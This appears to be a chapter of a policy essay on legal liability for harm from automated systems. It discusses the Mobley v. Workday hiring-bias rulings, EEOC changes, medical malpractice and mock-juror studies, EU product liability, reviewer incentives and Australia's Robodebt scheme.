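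Compensation is hard to calculate because each applicant lost the chance of a job rather than the job itself. If the employer hires one in 20 of the suitable people it interviews, it would have hired about six of the 120, but nobody can say which six. If the job would have left each of those six €20,000 better off, the total loss is €120,000, or €1,000 for each of the 120. Equal payments overcompensate most of them and badly undercompensate six, but they are still better than refusing to pay anyone on the grounds that no applicant can prove she was one of the six.

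Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to immediately inform the provider and then the national regulator. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify even if nobody was physically injured.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

An employer that carries out all seven steps may never end up in court. If it doesn't carry them out, the applicant has to find a company she can sue. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether she can sue the vendor. Derek Mobley is a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He says he applied for one of them at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

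Workday replied that US discrimination laws bind employers and employment agencies, and that it is neither. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was an agent of employers, because the federal laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates. She agreed that Mobley hadn't shown Workday to be an employment agency, because he didn't allege that it finds workers for employers.

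Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, and the employers who use it don't know this. The employers didn't intend to discriminate, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. This is a legal responsibility gap, but unlike the one Matthias described, it has an obvious culprit, the vendor. Petrin warns more generally that laws requiring knowledge or intent may not apply when an AI system causes harm, because there may be no person or company with the required state of mind.

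The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination, leaving the claim of *disparate impact*. A practice has a disparate impact, regardless of intent, if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer can't justify it.

The second ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025), allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join his age claim. Workday had argued that there was nobody to notify, because its software doesn't recommend candidates and can't reject anyone without some participation by the employer. Lin answered that Mobley alleges that the software participates in decisions, which is broader than rejecting people automatically and could include giving an employer a "low" match score.

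On this reasoning, an applicant whom the software ranks so low that nobody reads her application may have a claim, even though nobody formally rejected her. But if the software only applied criteria that the employer had chosen, it would be no different from a spreadsheet, and Workday wouldn't be liable.

The order also shows how hard it can be to find the people affected. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, and that a notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that widespread alleged discrimination is no reason to withhold notice. Workday's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data except under a court order, and graduation years could help identify people over 40. The invented employer could avoid this argument by writing an exception for suspected faults into its own contract with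 the vendor.

The third ruling, on 22 June 2026, concerned California's law against employment discrimination. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Workday argued that its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed. Under the state law, a vendor is directly liable for its own conduct on an employer's behalf, so an applicant doesn't have to prove a case against the employer first. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California, applicants in other states can use the law too.

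She also let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, argue that such tools treat signs of medical leave or recovery as proxies for illness. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* (2026) reports that these signs include gaps in employment. An applicant who had spent two years in cancer treatment might therefore have a claim against a tool with a career-gap penalty. But discrimination law gives no claim to many of the people a bad tool rejects. The woman who ran her dead brother's business, for example, probably wouldn't have one, because bereavement isn't a protected characteristic.

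### Nothing decided on the merits

All three rulings assume that the plaintiffs' plausible allegations are true. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates against anyone, or that Workday was in fact an employer's agent. The judge hasn't approved a class, so ITPro's statement that a class action "will be heard in court" goes too far. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked for approval in September, arguing that the case is too expensive and complex for individuals to bring alone.

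Workday denies the allegations. It told ITPro that "our customers maintain full control of their hiring process" and that its technology looks only at job qualifications. On 10 November it opposed the proposed class and asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It wants their claims dismissed in a way that leaves each of them free to sue separately, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), but few of them could afford to do so.

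Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog post about the two filings, gives more of the company's reasoning. Workday says that two different companies built the three challenged features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

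According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also points out that only 112 of the employers the applicants describe had switched on a challenged feature. Nearly 500 had not, yet applicants say that employers in both groups rejected them or never replied. Equal rejection rates in the two groups would be strong evidence for Workday. But nearly everyone who applies for hundreds of jobs is rejected by some employers and ignored by others, so it shows little that this happened with both groups.

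Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Few applicants have brought similar cases. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, cites experts who suggest that many applicants don't know that employers use such software. Those who do sue may never find out whether the employer used AI. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions showing that an employer can defeat a claim without a court deciding that question.

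### The federal government's retreat from disparate impact

Mobley's theory has lost the federal government's support. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on the Uniform Guidelines, which since 1978 have set out how employers should check a selection method for bias. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, the office concluded that the guidelines' interpretation of Title VII, the main discrimination statute, is unconstitutional if it makes employers liable for disparate effects alone. On 16 October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, submitted for final review a rule rescinding the guidelines' interpretive parts. The EEOC's agenda projected that the rule would take effect in January 2027.

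Title VII itself still provides for disparate impact claims, and an opinion from the executive branch doesn't bind the courts, but these developments change who brings the cases. National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* predicts that the agency will keep declining disparate impact charges and will give people letters that let them sue for themselves. Applicants will therefore need private lawyers, which makes the dispute over Workday's proposed class more important.

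Evidence may also become scarcer, because a separate EEOC proposal, at an earlier stage, would drop the duty to keep data that permits analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. If an employer stopped collecting this data, bias would be harder to prove and to notice, so the invented employer should keep its records whatever happens to the rule.

### Doctors, hospitals and manufacturers

A patient injured by bad advice from software can usually find a defendant more easily. Her doctor is negligent if the care falls below what a reasonably careful doctor would have given, whether he followed the software or overruled it. Following the software's recommendation isn't a defence in itself, though it may help show that he acted reasonably.

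The hospital is liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs. In the United States many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable for their negligence. The hospital can also be at fault itself, for example if it bought a tool that nobody had tested on patients like its own, or gave doctors two minutes for a decision that needs twenty.

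A manufacturer can be liable if its product is defective or lacks proper warnings. American manufacturers have two strong defences. First, they can often satisfy the duty to warn by warning the doctor, whom the courts call a "learned intermediary", and the blame then tends to shift to the doctor. Second, since *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), full federal approval of a high-risk device has blocked most state-law claims about its safety. Devices that reach the market by the quicker route of showing similarity to an existing product mostly lack that protection.

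Someone whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay is in a different position, as the Lokken and Cigna cases show. For Americans insured through an employer, federal law generally limits recovery to the benefit itself. A patient can recover the cost of denied rehabilitation, for example, but usually nothing for the injury caused by going without it. A wrong refusal may therefore cost the insurer little more than paying the claim would have.

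### How mock jurors judge a doctor who used AI

Almost no juries have decided such cases, so researchers have studied hypothetical ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults read about a doctor choosing a drug dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then judged whether the doctor's decision had been reasonable.

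When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care had no similar advantage. Participants seem to have given doctors credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI's advice.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) looked at missed diagnoses in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. About 1,300 people read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed version, the share who sided with the patient depended heavily on what the AI had found:

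| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used none | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and its all-clears are rarely wrong | 34% |
| It spotted the bleed | 73% |
| It spotted the bleed, but its alarms are often false | 49% |

The share of participants who found against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher when the radiologist overruled a correct alarm than when no AI was used. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to act on every alarm, so patients will undergo more unnecessary scans and treatment. Telling participants about false alarms removed the effect in this version. Hospitals should therefore measure and record how often the tool is wrong, which would help an honest doctor defend a reasonable decision to disagree with it.

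These participants each read a short text alone, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The percentages probably won't carry over to a courtroom, but the incentive might, because doctors don't need to know their exact risk of losing a case to practise defensively.

### Europe's new product law and the proposal it lost

The EU's new directive on defective products applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless.

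Even that can be too hard to prove when only the manufacturer knows how the software works. As Bauer explains, the directive therefore provides for disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or private data, so a patient harmed by a diagnostic program could claim under it. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own, so a rejected job applicant could not.

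A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims that depend on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer finds no proposal to replace it. The applicant can still rely on national discrimination law. She can also claim compensation if the employer broke the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and she suffered damage as a result, but she has to prove the breach and the resulting damage largely without new help.

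### Why punishing reviewers can backfire

Punishing reviewers more harshly may not make them miss fewer errors, because an employer hardly ever notices when a recruiter wrongly confirms a rejection, but soon notices when she wrongly overturns one.

Suppose rescuing a suitable applicant is worth 1 to her, because she cares about doing the job well, and either kind of mistake costs her a penalty *A* if someone discovers it. Her wrong overrides always come to light, and her wrong confirmations do so with probability *q*. If she thinks there is a probability *p* that the tool is wrong about a file, she does better by overturning it when

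*p* > *A* / (1 + *A* + *qA*).

If *q* is 2% and the penalty is 0.5, she overturns a rejection when she thinks it is at least 33% likely to be wrong. If the penalty is 5, she needs to be 82% sure. The stated penalty is the same for both mistakes, but when it is made ten times heavier, she learns to agree with the tool.

A reviewer punished only for missing errors would overturn almost everything. She might also resign, or stop reporting mistakes she discovers later, which would deprive the employer of its best chance to find the other people affected. In medicine, reviewers can also face pressure to follow the system's alarms, since Bernstein's mock jurors punished radiologists for ignoring one.

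Reviewers can still face consequences for neglecting their work. If a recruiter approves files without opening them when she had time to read them, her employer can discipline her whether or not an applicant suffered, because she could easily have avoided the failure. The employer should treat an honest misjudgment as information about the review. Whoever set the workload and chose the tool should face the heavier consequences.

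Heavier penalties on companies also have limits. Bauer models contracts in which a provider promises to pay if its human back-up fails. The promise has to be large enough to compensate the client, but no larger than the provider could pay or a court would enforce. The model's figures are calibrated, not estimated from observed markets, and Bauer runs a compliance firm. Even so, a small vendor without insurance can't compensate thousands of applicants however liable it is, and Bauer reports that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An employer should check a vendor's insurance before relying on its promise to pay.

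### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the few cases in which the whole sequence, from the automated decision to the repayment and the search for those responsible, is on the public record. Its very simple software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings she had reported to the welfare agency.

A woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have earned A$26,000 in all. Averaging that over the year gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported no income. Officials used to investigate such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, the agency could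 treat the average as their real income and demand money back.

The government had many chances to stop. Its own lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, repeatedly ruled that debts based on averaging alone had no legal basis. The department didn't appeal, which would have risked a binding judgment. It corrected the individual decisions but never looked for other people affected, and it kept sending notices.

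The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy, approving the settlement of a class action, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund what it had collected, cancel the rest, and pay an additional A$112 million, which was less than A$300 for each person who had paid, before legal costs. In September 2025, after new evidence had led to an appeal, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

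Much of that evidence came from a royal commission, an official inquiry with power to compel witnesses, which reported in July 2023. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. It blamed ministers and senior officials by name, and found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects the finding.

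Taxpayers paid all the compensation for Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct 97 times in total. It could penalise only those who still worked in the public service, so the former heads faced public criticism but no formal sanction. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025. At that point, more than five years after the scheme collapsed, nobody had faced criminal charges over it.

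### What the law leaves to the product owner

Legal claims in these cases are mostly against organisations and licensed professionals. The Australian government repaid the debts, Workday is the defendant in Mobley's case, and an injured patient sues her doctor, the hospital or a manufacturer. The person who decided what the system was for and how it worked is rarely a party. In her 2024 ruling, Lin noted that individual supervisors aren't personally liable under Title VII or the federal age discrimination law, because an employer that has to pay damages can be expected to correct its staff. The head of recruitment would therefore not be personally liable under these laws, even if she had known about the career-gap penalty for years.

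Unlike a doctor, a product owner has no licence to lose. Company directors have legal duties to their companies, but Petrin finds that courts have so far given almost no specific guidance on what those duties require for AI. The UK's regime for senior managers in finance is an exception, but most product owners are too junior to fall under it.

The duty defended earlier, to look for errors, correct them and stop the system if necessary, is therefore mainly internal and moral. An applicant generally can't enforce it against the head of recruitment, but the employer can, through the head of recruitment's job description, her pay and an independent check on her work. The employer also has a reason to enforce it, since it will have to pay if she neglects it.

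One advantage of an internal duty over liability is that it applies before anyone is harmed. Its weakness is that the person who holds it can leave the job. So the employer could hold back part of the head of recruitment's bonus for two or three years and release it only after an audit of the decisions made while she held the post.
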